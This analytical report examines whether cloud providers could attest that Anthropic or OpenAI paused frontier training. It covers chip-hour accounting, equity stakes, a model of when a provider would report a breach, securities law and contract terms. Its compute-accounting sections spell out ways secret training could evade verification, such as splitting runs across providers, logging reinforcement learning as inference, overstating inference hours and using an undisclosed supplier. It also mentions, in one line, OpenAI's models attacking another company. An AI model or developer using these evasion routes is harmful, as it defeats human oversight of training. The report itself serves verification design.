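The chips may belong to yet another company. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company to buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries expected from 2027. Cape Fear Advisors list another such company, which bought Google's chips and leases them back to Anthropic. They also found a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf site in Kentucky, for delivery across 2027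 and 2028.

Heim and colleagues had in mind a provider that owns the chips, runs the network and bills the customer. In these newer arrangements, a financing company may own the chips, a landlord may run the building, and Anthropic may control most of the software. The landlord could report how much power the site drew but might have no access to the chips' counters or the traffic between chips. The financing company may know only whether Anthropic has paid its rent. As these sites open, a smaller share of Anthropic's computing will sit with companies that know enough to attest that training has stopped.

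### Where OpenAI computes

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, so its records would have covered nearly all of OpenAI's computing. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts. OpenAI valued its agreement with Oracle at more than $300 billion over five years. CoreWeave put its OpenAI contracts at up to $22.4 billion, and Amazon announced one worth $38 billion over seven years. Google also began supplying OpenAI with cloud capacity in 2025.

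These sums come from 2025 company announcements, so they are less current than Anthropic's figures, and later deals have probably changed some of them. Amazon (2026) said in its first-quarter 2026 results that OpenAI had committed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own accelerator, from 2027. Anthropic will use up to five gigawatts of the same chips.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave each supply computing to both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two developers promised each other to pause training, each would rely partly on its own suppliers to confirm that the other had stopped.

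A developer with this many suppliers can also move work between them. Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs to chips across its clouds, mainly to save money and avoid depending on one supplier. Anthropic holds that software's records, which are probably the closest thing to a full account of its computing.

### How compute accounting works

Compute accounting compares the computing that providers supplied with what the developer says it used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes it for a single data center. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, outsiders check that the register is correct, and the data center shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The same procedure can cover a developer if all its suppliers take part.

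*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, makes compute accounting one part of a larger scheme. The scheme is meant for agreements between states, but its two halves also suit a developer's pause.

**Check the declared uses.** The developer reports what it ran, and a verifier tests the report in two ways:

- It confirms that the declared work really happened as described, for example by repeating a sample of it on other chips and comparing the results.
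- It confirms that the work complied with the rule. For a pause, the declared jobs must have left the model's weights unchanged.

**Look for undeclared uses.** This half also has two parts:

- Compute accounting looks for gaps in the record of known data centers.
- A wider search looks for data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that nobody declared.

One provider could help with everything except the wider search, and only for its own clusters. Its attestation would cover a partial check of declared uses and a search for gaps in its own data centers.

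Baker and colleagues say that the technical parts of their scheme could probably be evaded until researchers solve several open problems. They also say it covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months. A secret run during OpenAI's September pause, or even Anthropic's longer delay, could be too short for the scheme to cover.

### An example in chip-hours

Suppose a developer has four providers that together supply 100,000 accelerators for a 30-day pause. That comes to 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours. The developer's inference logs explain 60 million of them, and nobody knows what the chips did for the other 12 million. If each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the largest training run that could fit into the gap is:

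12,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. If accounts covered 83% of the developer's computing, the remaining 17% would therefore be enough for a training run almost that large.

The speed is an assumption. It is 40% of Shavit's round figure for an H100's peak, slightly more than the 34% utilization that Heim and colleagues assumed. The example also takes the logs at face value, treats every missing hour as a working hour, and assumes that the four providers are the only ones. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

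| Change to the example | Unexplained chip-hours | Largest run that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 12 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Each accelerator performs 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second | 12 million | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Power records show that chips were idle for 10% of the supplied hours | 4.8 million | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Inference needed only 54 million chip-hours, and the logs overstate it | 18 million | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
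| A fifth supplier, missing from the list, provides another 20,000 accelerators | 26.4 million | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The fifth supplier makes the most difference, although it adds only 20% more chips. None of its hours appear in the accounts, so all of them are available for training. The four original providers could all sign accurate attestations without knowing it existed.

A subtler problem is that a developer could overstate how much computing its work required. For example, it might claim that answering customers took 60 million chip-hours when 54 million would have been enough. Repeating a sample of the answers would confirm that they were real, but not how many hours they should have taken. To detect the overstatement, a verifier would have to estimate how efficiently the work could have run on those machines, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

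The missing hours are also much less useful to a cheater if they are scattered. Twelve million chip-hours equal about 16,700 accelerators running for the whole month, but nobody could pretrain a frontier model on those hours if they were idle minutes between customers' requests. The providers' reservation and traffic records could help show whether the hours came in usable blocks.

Scher and Thiergart warn, however, that developers may learn to spread one large run over several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. In the example, an even split would put about 4,200 chips at each provider. That is enough for a run of only 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so each provider might truthfully attest that it had seen no run of GPT-4's size, even if the developer had completed one across all of them. Providers would therefore have to report their unexplained hours even when the number looked small.

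The smaller the training run a relying party wants to rule out, the more complete the accounts must be. At the speed assumed here, ruling out a run of GPT-4's estimated size means explaining about 80% of the 72 million hours. Ruling out one the size of PaLM, at 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, means explaining about 97.5%. The required share also rises with fleet size, and a developer with a million accelerators would have to explain 98% of their hours to rule out even the GPT-4-sized run. Existing contracts already cover fleets of that size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, and at that rate Anthropic's five gigawatts of Trainium would match roughly 5 million H100s.

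RL is harder to catch this way, because a developer could truthfully log the model's attempts at tasks as inference, and those hours would then count as explained. To prevent this, the logs would have to distinguish paying customers' requests from the developer's own use of its models, and someone would have to compare the customers' share with their bills.

### What a complete statement would require

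The developer would first have to sign a list of every company that supplied it with accelerators during the pause, including landlords, leasing companies and sellers of short-term capacity. Each supplier would then report the chip-hours it delivered, by site and chip type, and attest to what it could see of their use. The developer would account for each block of hours in enough detail for someone to check a sample.

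The suppliers would need common rules for counting computing hours. If a cloud company fills an order with machines it rents from another company, both may report the same hours. Amazon also sells access to Claude and to OpenAI's models through Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Amazon's records might be better evidence of that inference than the developer's, and the rules would also have to cover whose account those hours belong in.

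Nobody could be certain that the list was complete. Koopmanschap and Barten, who also write about agreements between states, argue that finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and located the facilities that house 15%. The search covered only large facilities, so a more thorough one would find more. But a chip's owner is often not its user, so knowing that SpaceX owns a GPU does not reveal whether Anthropic rents it.

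A company buying from commercial suppliers should be easier to check than a government hiding a data center. Suppliers expect payment, so a contract the company didn't disclose would still leave invoices, bank transfers and employees who had worked on it. Baker and colleagues suggest financial audits as a supplementary check and rate whistleblower programs as relatively simple to set up. Published accounts would help less during a short pause, because a quarterly total for computing doesn't show which machines ran in a particular fortnight.

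Someone would also have to add up the reports. The developer already has most of the figures, but it is the party under suspicion. A provider that collected the reports would learn how much computing its rivals had sold and to whom. Anthropic warns in its filing that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its computing needs and use it to compete with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues' proposal to pool reports in a common format would therefore work only if each provider reported separately to a neutral body. That body could publish the number of unexplained chip-hours without revealing any provider's share.

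The total would still be complete only if every provider took part. If one of the four providers in the example supplied a quarter of the machines and refused to report, 18 million chip-hours would go unexplained even if the other three accounted for all of theirs. That is more than enough for a training run of GPT-4's estimated size.

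## What the equity stakes are worth and how they affect reporting

Even a provider with complete records might not report a breach, because doing so would probably lower the value of its stake in the developer.

Anthropic went public at $83 a share and closed its first day of trading at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). By December 4 the shares had reached $126.00, which valued the company at about $1.66 trillion, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). OpenAI has no public share price. In November it sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to CNBC reporting cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

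The stake values in the table are based on $126 a share for Anthropic and a total value of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI. The last column shows how much the provider would lose if the developer's value fell by a tenth.

| Provider | Developer | Holding | Value | Loss from a 10% fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 24% | $300 billion | $30 billion |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7%, shares only | $242 billion | $24 billion |
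| Amazon | Anthropic | 23.8%, if it converted all its notes | $438 billion | $44 billion |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% | $223 billion | $22 billion |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Roughly 1.8% to 5.9% | $22 billion to $73 billion | $2 billion to $7 billion |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | $1 billion of shares bought at the listing, plus any earlier purchases | At least $1.5 billion | At least $150 million |

### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

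Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Much of that went into convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). At a market price of $126, the value of an unconverted note rises and falls almost exactly with the value of the shares Amazon could exchange it for. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares therefore understate how much it gains or loses when Anthropic's value changes. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would hold 3.48 billion shares in total, according to Asianet Newsable.

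Amazon did not convert everything because it chose not to waive a 12% limit on its ownership. Infobae doesn't explain how that limit fits with a 14.7% holding. The limit may restrict only further conversions or count shares on a different basis. Both percentages in the table are also projections from before the sale closed. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion ordinary shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), and any new shares beyond those in the projections would have reduced the percentages slightly.

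Google's stake is also capped, at 14.99%. In April, Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion immediately and the rest as Anthropic reaches milestones (Fortune, 2026). Google bought $10 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's IPO, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) counts that purchase toward the commitment, which leaves up to $20 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Google can tie the later money to Anthropic's revenue, but Anthropic redacted the targets in the published contracts.

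### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, and the smaller holdings

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. The value of Microsoft's stake has more than doubled since then.

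Amazon also holds a much smaller stake in OpenAI, and Microsoft holds one in Anthropic. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion, with $15 billion immediately and the rest if OpenAI met certain conditions. At the round's $852 billion valuation, $15 billion would buy about 1.8% of the company and $50 billion about 5.9%. Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025 and bought $1 billion of shares at the listing.

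These second stakes could make a provider more willing to report one developer than the other. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost Amazon at most about $7 billion, and a rise of less than 2% in Anthropic's shares would make up for it. Such a rise is plausible, since Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% on December 4, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running nearly 20% below its internal target, while Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD fell by around 8%. Amazon might therefore be a more candid witness about OpenAI than about Anthropic, as long as nobody suspected it of exaggerating.

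Asking chipmakers to confirm that training has stopped would not avoid the problem. Nvidia bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought another $5 billion between them. Nvidia has also invested about $30 billion in OpenAI.

### Votes, board seats and information

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to supply information about their partnerships. A year later its staff reported, in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, that the providers had acquired equity and some rights to a share of revenue. The providers also had rights of consultation, control or exclusivity, which varied by partnership. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on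 their investors' cloud services.

The staff warned that the partnerships could harm competition by giving providers sensitive technical and business information that other companies couldn't get. The same access would help a provider attest that training has stopped, because a well-informed provider is more likely to notice a breach. However, the report describes contracts from 2024 and earlier, and both developers have since changed their ownership structures.

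Amazon and Google now have almost no formal say in Anthropic. They hold Class N shares, which, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no votes except where the law requires them. These shares generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. Amazon said in 2024 that it would not have a board seat, and court documents made public in 2025 showed that Google had neither a seat nor an observer on the board.

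Microsoft had a nonvoting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. Since the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed all of the company's directors. None of the three providers could use its shares to order a developer to stop training.

The cloud providers' shares also entitle them to little information about training. Anthropic's filing includes an investors' rights agreement, which usually gives large shareholders regular financial statements until the company goes public. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where any shareholder with a proper purpose can ask to inspect certain company records, such as board minutes. Minutes might show when the directors approved a pause, but they wouldn't list the jobs that ran on a cluster.

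Microsoft's position is somewhat better because it also has rights to use OpenAI's models. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that these rights ran through 2032, although the two companies changed some of their terms the following April. A company that receives new models learns that they exist, but usually not when the developer trained them. Nearly everything a provider could learn about training would come from running the machines. The shares mainly affect what reporting a breach would cost the provider.

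### A model of the decision to report

The model below is an original and deliberately simple one, and its letters have different meanings from those in earlier formulas. Suppose a provider discovers that a developer has trained a model during a pause. If it reports the breach, it loses:

A = sΔV + m − r

Here s is the share of the developer that the provider owns, and ΔV is how much the report lowers the developer's value. The variable m is the profit the provider would lose on computing it sells to the developer, and r is what the provider's own AI products would gain from the developer's trouble.

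The provider could instead sign a clean attestation and say nothing. Let q be the chance that someone else exposes the breach, which depends largely on whether anyone independent is checking. If that happens, the developer's value falls anyway, so the provider loses A. It also pays an extra penalty, L, for having hidden the breach. The expected cost of silence is therefore q(A + L). Reporting costs less when A < q(A + L), which simplifies to:

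(1 − q)A < qL

Microsoft owns 24% of OpenAI. If OpenAI's valuation fell 10% from $1.25 trillion, and m and r were zero, A would be $30 billion. If silence had a 50% chance of being exposed, Microsoft would do better by reporting only if L exceeded $30 billion. At a 90% chance, L would need to exceed only about $3.3 billion. With the same 10% fall from the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI first sought, A would be $33.6 billion, and L would have to exceed $33.6 billion at a 50% chance of exposure or about $3.7 billion at a 90% chance.

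The next table gives the smallest sufficient L for each of the three large holdings, again assuming a 10% fall and including Amazon's notes.

| Chance of exposure | Microsoft, reporting OpenAI | Amazon, reporting Anthropic | Google, reporting Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $270 billion | $395 billion | $201 billion |
| 50% | $30 billion | $44 billion | $22 billion |
| 90% | $3.3 billion | $4.9 billion | $2.5 billion |

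Raising the chance of exposure from 50% to 90% does as much to encourage reporting as multiplying the penalty by nine.

The 10% fall is a guess, because no provider is known to have reported a breach of this kind. The nearest event is Anthropic's announcement on November 30 that it would delay pretraining, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. MarketBeat's automated report, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, listed the delay as bad news, alongside good news about the company's growth and its addition to a share index. So the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, and a broken promise would probably alarm them more than a voluntary delay. The shares have also been volatile, gaining 45.8% in the five trading days to December 3 (finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026)). A lasting fall of 30% is easy to imagine, and would triple every figure in the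 table.

A fall in an AI developer's value would also affect Amazon's reported results sooner than Microsoft's. Amazon records changes in Anthropic's value as its own gains or losses, so a sharp fall would probably reduce its reported results within the same quarter. It booked $16.8 billion of pretax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune reported, and marked up its Anthropic preferred stock by $50.5 billion in the second, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Microsoft instead books a share of OpenAI's profits and losses, so OpenAI's value could drop by a tenth without much immediate effect on Microsoft's earnings. Under pressure to meet a quarterly target, Microsoft's executives might therefore find it easier to report a breach than Amazon's would, even if the eventual loss were the same.

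The provider also could not safely avoid the loss by selling its shares before reporting, because US law can treat trading on a customer's confidential information as insider trading.

### What a false attestation could cost

In the United States, most of the legal part of L would come from securities fraud. Rule 10b-5, under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, forbids materially false statements in connection with buying or selling securities. Investors who sue must show that they relied on the statement, that it caused their loss, and that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was. Anthropic's investors could show reliance more easily, because courts can presume that people who buy shares on an efficient public market relied on public information about them. OpenAI's private investors would probably have to prove that they themselves relied on the attestation.

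Staying silent is much safer for the provider than falsely attesting that training has stopped. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a pure omission doesn't violate the part of SEC Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, because there must be a statement that the omission makes misleading. A provider that had signed nothing could probably watch a developer break its pause and say nothing without violating that part of the rule.

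The attestation should also come directly from the provider. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Court held that only a person or company with ultimate authority over a statement counts as having made it. If Anthropic announced that Amazon had privately confirmed a pause, Amazon could argue that the statement was Anthropic's. *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) weakened that defense for people who knowingly pass on someone else's false statement, but an attestation published under Amazon's name would avoid most of the argument.

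Lawsuits by Anthropic's investors could be expensive, but perhaps not expensive enough to make Amazon report. Suppose a false attestation kept the share price $12.60 too high (10% of the December 4 price), and only the 1.127 billion shares from the public sale were trading. If all of them were sold at the inflated price, the buyers would lose about $14 billion in total. Settlements usually recover only a fraction of such losses. The largest in the United States, over the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, were about $7 billion and $6 billion. A settlement of that size would be enough to make Amazon report if the chance of exposure were 90%, but far too small if it were 50%.

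The person who signs the attestation has different incentives from the provider. Under the 1934 act, a willful violation can bring a company a fine of up to $25 million, which is trivial compared with A, but it can bring an individual up to 20 years in prison. An engineer or executive who owns few of the provider's shares would gain little by lying to protect its stake and could lose a great deal. A relying party should therefore want a named person's signature on the attestation, preferably that of someone who knows what the records show.

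Deception law would add less. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. But a first violation usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks the order. The Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) also took away the commission's main way to recover customers' money through the courts.

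Other liability would depend on who had relied on the attestation. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A rival developer that had stopped its own training because of the attestation could sue for misrepresentation. Many states would allow the suit even if the provider had only been careless, although courts generally reserve claims based on carelessness for people the speaker meant to inform. The rival would therefore have a much stronger claim if the attestation were addressed to it by name than if the provider had only posted it on its website.

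The largest part of L may be commercial. Amazon was worth $2.79 trillion in mid-November, so a 2% fall in its share price would cost its shareholders $56 billion, more than the $44 billion it would lose on Anthropic in the example. Cloud customers depend on their provider's statements about security and privacy, and a provider caught lying about one customer might lose the trust of others. If that caused a 2% fall, reporting would make sense even if the chance of exposure were 50%. But moving a large business to another cloud is slow and expensive, and many customers wouldn't care about a false statement that a developer had paused, so it would be unwise to count on a fall of that size.

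Reporting also has legal risks. Providers promise their customers confidentiality, and a mistaken report could reduce a developer's value by billions and lead to a lawsuit. For example, a provider relying on power readings could mistake an evaluation of a finished model for training. These risks would add to A unless the developer had agreed in advance to let the provider report what it found.

The model leaves out some easier choices. A provider could refuse to sign, or it could sign a narrower statement, such as that it had seen no large pretraining run. Neither would be a lie, so neither would bring much legal risk. It could also avoid looking closely. Fraud generally requires knowledge or recklessness, and a provider that relied on billing records might sincerely say it had seen no evidence of training. A provider with a large stake is probably more likely to do one of these things than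 to knowingly sign a false statement. The relying party should therefore pay attention to what the attestation omits and to any change in its wording between periods.

### Why a shareholder might want a genuine pause

A company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake also has reason to want dangerous training to stop. OpenAI's models attacked another company in July, and a worse accident could ruin the developer responsible. By this argument, Amazon's 23.8% stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to monitor more carefully, because it would share the loss.

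The model can include this. Let V be the developer's value and p the chance that the secret training run causes an accident that destroys all of it. Assume that a report would prevent the accident. Silence then carries an extra expected cost of about psV. With L, m and r all at zero, reporting pays when:

psV > (1 − q)sΔV

The provider's share, s, appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving p > (1 − q)ΔV/V. With a 10% fall in value and a 50% chance of exposure, the provider should report if it thinks the risk of a ruinous accident is above 5%. With a 90% chance of exposure, the threshold is 1%. These thresholds are the same for a company that owns 1% of the developer and one that owns 24%, because a bigger stake increases the provider's losses from an accident and from reporting in the same proportion.

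The argument is stronger when it includes losses outside the stake. An accident at Anthropic could bring new restrictions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's own AI products, or damage their data centers and their customers' systems. A provider that stayed silent would risk those losses however small its stake was. How much they would change its decision depends on how dangerous it thinks the run is. A provider might well conclude that a few weeks of secret training carried much less than a 5% chance of disaster, and people who study these risks disagree widely about such estimates.

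Even a provider that took the danger seriously might tell no one except the developer, and insist that the run stop. If the developer agreed, the danger would pass and the provider's stake would keep its value. But a rival that had paused in return would never learn that the developer had trained for ten days, and an attestation that reported no breaches for the whole period would be false. The rival would be better protected if the attestation had to list every breach, including those that had ended.

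A public report becomes more attractive to the providers if the developer refuses to stop. They can't force it to stop with their votes, so they would have to persuade it, cut off its access to the machines if their contracts allowed that, or tell the relying party. A provider that feared an accident would then have a strong reason to speak, and because of the refusal, it would be much harder to believe if it later claimed not to have known about the breach.

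## What the providers earn from the developers' computing

Providers that report a breach could lose money on their computing sales to the developers as well as on their shares in them. The worked figures for the reporting model left out the computing business by setting the lost profit, m, to zero. Because of the contracts, a provider usually loses little from these sales when a customer stops training for a few weeks, so they give it little reason to avoid finding out that the customer has secretly started again. If the pause lasts several years, the provider is more likely to lose money and to prefer not to know.

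### How much business the developers bring

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 30, 2026, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total revenue of $92.3 billion, Infobae reported. In the fiscal year to June, OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion, or about $6 billion a quarter. The $10 billion is more than Microsoft earned that quarter from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. An August analysis attributed about 70% of the revenue of Microsoft's AI business to OpenAI (Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*).

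OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. These are unpaid bills for past transactions, not additional revenue. They equal about 66 days of sales at that quarter's rate, which would be normal for a large business customer. But Microsoft might struggle to collect the money if a report of secret training caused a crisis at OpenAI.

For Amazon and Google, the best guide is backlog, the contracted revenue that a provider hasn't yet earned. The backlog at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was $578 billion in the third quarter, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of the company's earnings call. Google Cloud's was $561 billion, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли*. Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings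 Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). The table compares these totals with the developers' known commitments. Amazon's includes a further $100 billion over eight years that OpenAI agreed to in February, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026).

| Provider | Backlog | Developers' commitments | Rough share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | OpenAI $250 billion, Anthropic at least $47.2 billion | 44% |
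| Amazon | $578 billion | Anthropic at least $110 billion, OpenAI $138 billion | 43% |
| Google | $561 billion | Anthropic at least $121.3 billion | 22% |

The shares for Microsoft and Amazon are probably a little high, because the developers have already used some of the computing. Microsoft's share is plausible, since the company told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog. Google's share could be too low, because it leaves out whatever OpenAI buys from Google and Google's part of the extra TPU capacity that Anthropic plans to buy from 2028.

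A customer can make up a large share of a provider's backlog but a small share of its sales next year. Google expects to turn more than 55% of its backlog into revenue within 24 months, but its contract with Anthropic runs until 2033. Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum commitment would be about $17 billion a year, compared with at least $154 billion a year that Google expects from its whole backlog.

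### How take-or-pay works

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for an agreed amount of computing whether or not it uses it. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, which the contract calls a true-up. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract, according to NDTV Profit. Its minimum commitments to Google and Microsoft also apply regardless of use, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

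These terms protect the provider's income during a pause, but they also remove a possible outside check. If Anthropic paid only for what it used, a sudden drop in its spending would be evidence that it had stopped something. When it owes the minimum regardless of use, its payments could look much the same whether or not it paused that quarter.

The cancellation clause adds to the legal risk of reporting. If Amazon disclosed Anthropic's training without permission, Anthropic might argue that this was a material breach and end the contract. Whether a court would agree depends on the contract's wording. If Anthropic consented in advance to truthful reports, that would remove this risk too.

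### A pause of six weeks

Suppose that Anthropic stops all training for six weeks and that training normally takes half of the computing it buys from Amazon. The $110 billion minimum, spread evenly over ten years, comes to $11 billion a year, or $1.27 billion for the six weeks. The training half is worth about $630 million.

| Contract and use of the training chips | Anthropic pays for six weeks | Amazon loses |
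| --- | --- | --- |
| Take-or-pay, chips idle | $1.27 billion | Nothing |
| Take-or-pay, chips moved to inference | $1.27 billion | Nothing |
| Payment by use, chips idle | $0.63 billion | $630 million |
| Payment by use, Amazon rents 80% of the chips to others | $0.63 billion | About $130 million |

The largest loss in the table is only 3.6% of the $17.8 billion in operating income that Amazon reported for AWS in the third quarter. If the chips sat idle under a take-or-pay contract, Amazon might make slightly more profit, because it would receive the same payment and use less electricity.

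Anthropic would probably not leave its chips idle during a pause in training. It said in April that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, and it has since bought short-term computing elsewhere because customers' demand exceeded its contracted capacity. A pause would free chips to meet that demand. Amazon could probably find other customers for any chips that Anthropic gave back. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that even $220 billion of capital spending would not give the company enough capacity for this year's demand, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. In October he said that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast.

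Take-or-pay gives less protection if Anthropic is already buying more than the minimum. If it were spending $22 billion a year at Amazon, a pause that halved its use for six weeks would bring its payments down to exactly the minimum, and Amazon would lose the $1.27 billion difference. That spending figure is probably too high, since Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure from all suppliers in the first half of 2026. If the companies compare spending with the commitment only every few years, Anthropic could pause now and make up the shortfall later. Amazon would then lose only the interest, which at 5% is about $32 million on $630 million paid a year late.

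Microsoft's results offer some evidence from real pauses. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning in August and stopped training its most capable models for 11 days from late September. Most of both pauses fell in a quarter when OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion, well above the previous year's average. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI also trains on other companies' machines and its business was growing fast enough to hide a small loss. But if the September pause had halved Microsoft's income from OpenAI for 11 days, it would have cost Microsoft about $600 million, or 0.6% of its revenue for the quarter.

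Lost computing sales give a provider little reason to hide a breach of a pause that lasts a few weeks. The loss would be tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars that Amazon or Microsoft could lose on its shares in a developer.

### A pause of several years

A long pause could stop the developer from buying more than its minimum. Jassy expects AWS revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If Anthropic's spending at Amazon grew by 40% a year from $11 billion, it would reach $15.4 billion in 2027 and $21.6 billion in 2028. If Anthropic instead paused for those two years and paid only the minimum, Amazon would lose about $15 billion in sales, or $5.8 billion of profit at AWS's third-quarter operating margin of 39%.

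Amazon would lose more profit if it had already built data centers for the expected growth, because it would still have to pay for them. In the first nine months of 2026, AWS added around $147 billion of property and equipment and had sales of $125.8 billion. Jeremy Roberts, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Observer that slower sales growth could put pressure on Amazon's margins. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was already negative $42.4 billion over the year to September.

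The losses could also outlast the pause. If Anthropic's spending stayed at the minimum from 2029 through 2035 instead of at $21.6 billion a year, Amazon would lose $89 billion of sales and about $34 billion of profit, including losses from the first two years. Discounted at 10% a year, the lost profit is worth about $21 billion today. A report that led to this outcome would cost Amazon about $65 billion, counting the $44 billion it could lose on its Anthropic shares and notes. The penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile would rise by the same proportion, roughly half.

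Selling computing to OpenAI could come to matter more to Microsoft than its OpenAI shares. At the latest quarterly rate, OpenAI would bring Microsoft $40 billion in revenue a year. At a 30% margin, a figure assumed here for illustration, Microsoft would make $12 billion a year. Losing that profit for two and a half years would cost it as much as a 10% fall in the value of its stake.

These estimates assume that nobody else would rent the machines. If only Anthropic paused, other AI companies might take much of the capacity. In a joint pause, Amazon would find it harder to rent out the capacity, because OpenAI, one of its most obvious replacement customers, would also have stopped training. Inference would continue, but it might not grow quickly enough to fill data centers that Amazon had planned partly for training.

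The provider also has to consider whether the developer could keep paying. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that a company that had bought computing years ahead could go bankrupt if it predicted growth a year too soon, or if its revenue grew fivefold a year when it had expected tenfold. Anthropic has since raised a great deal of money. It held $131.7 billion at the end of June, and its November share sale and private placement raised about $117 billion more before fees, excluding shares sold by existing holders. The total is roughly $249 billion, ignoring what it has earned and spent since June.

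Anthropic owes more than $70 billion for computing over 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the nine months to September (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Subtracting first-half revenue leaves $16.9 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of about $68 billion. Its other operating costs ran at about $16 billion a year in the first half.

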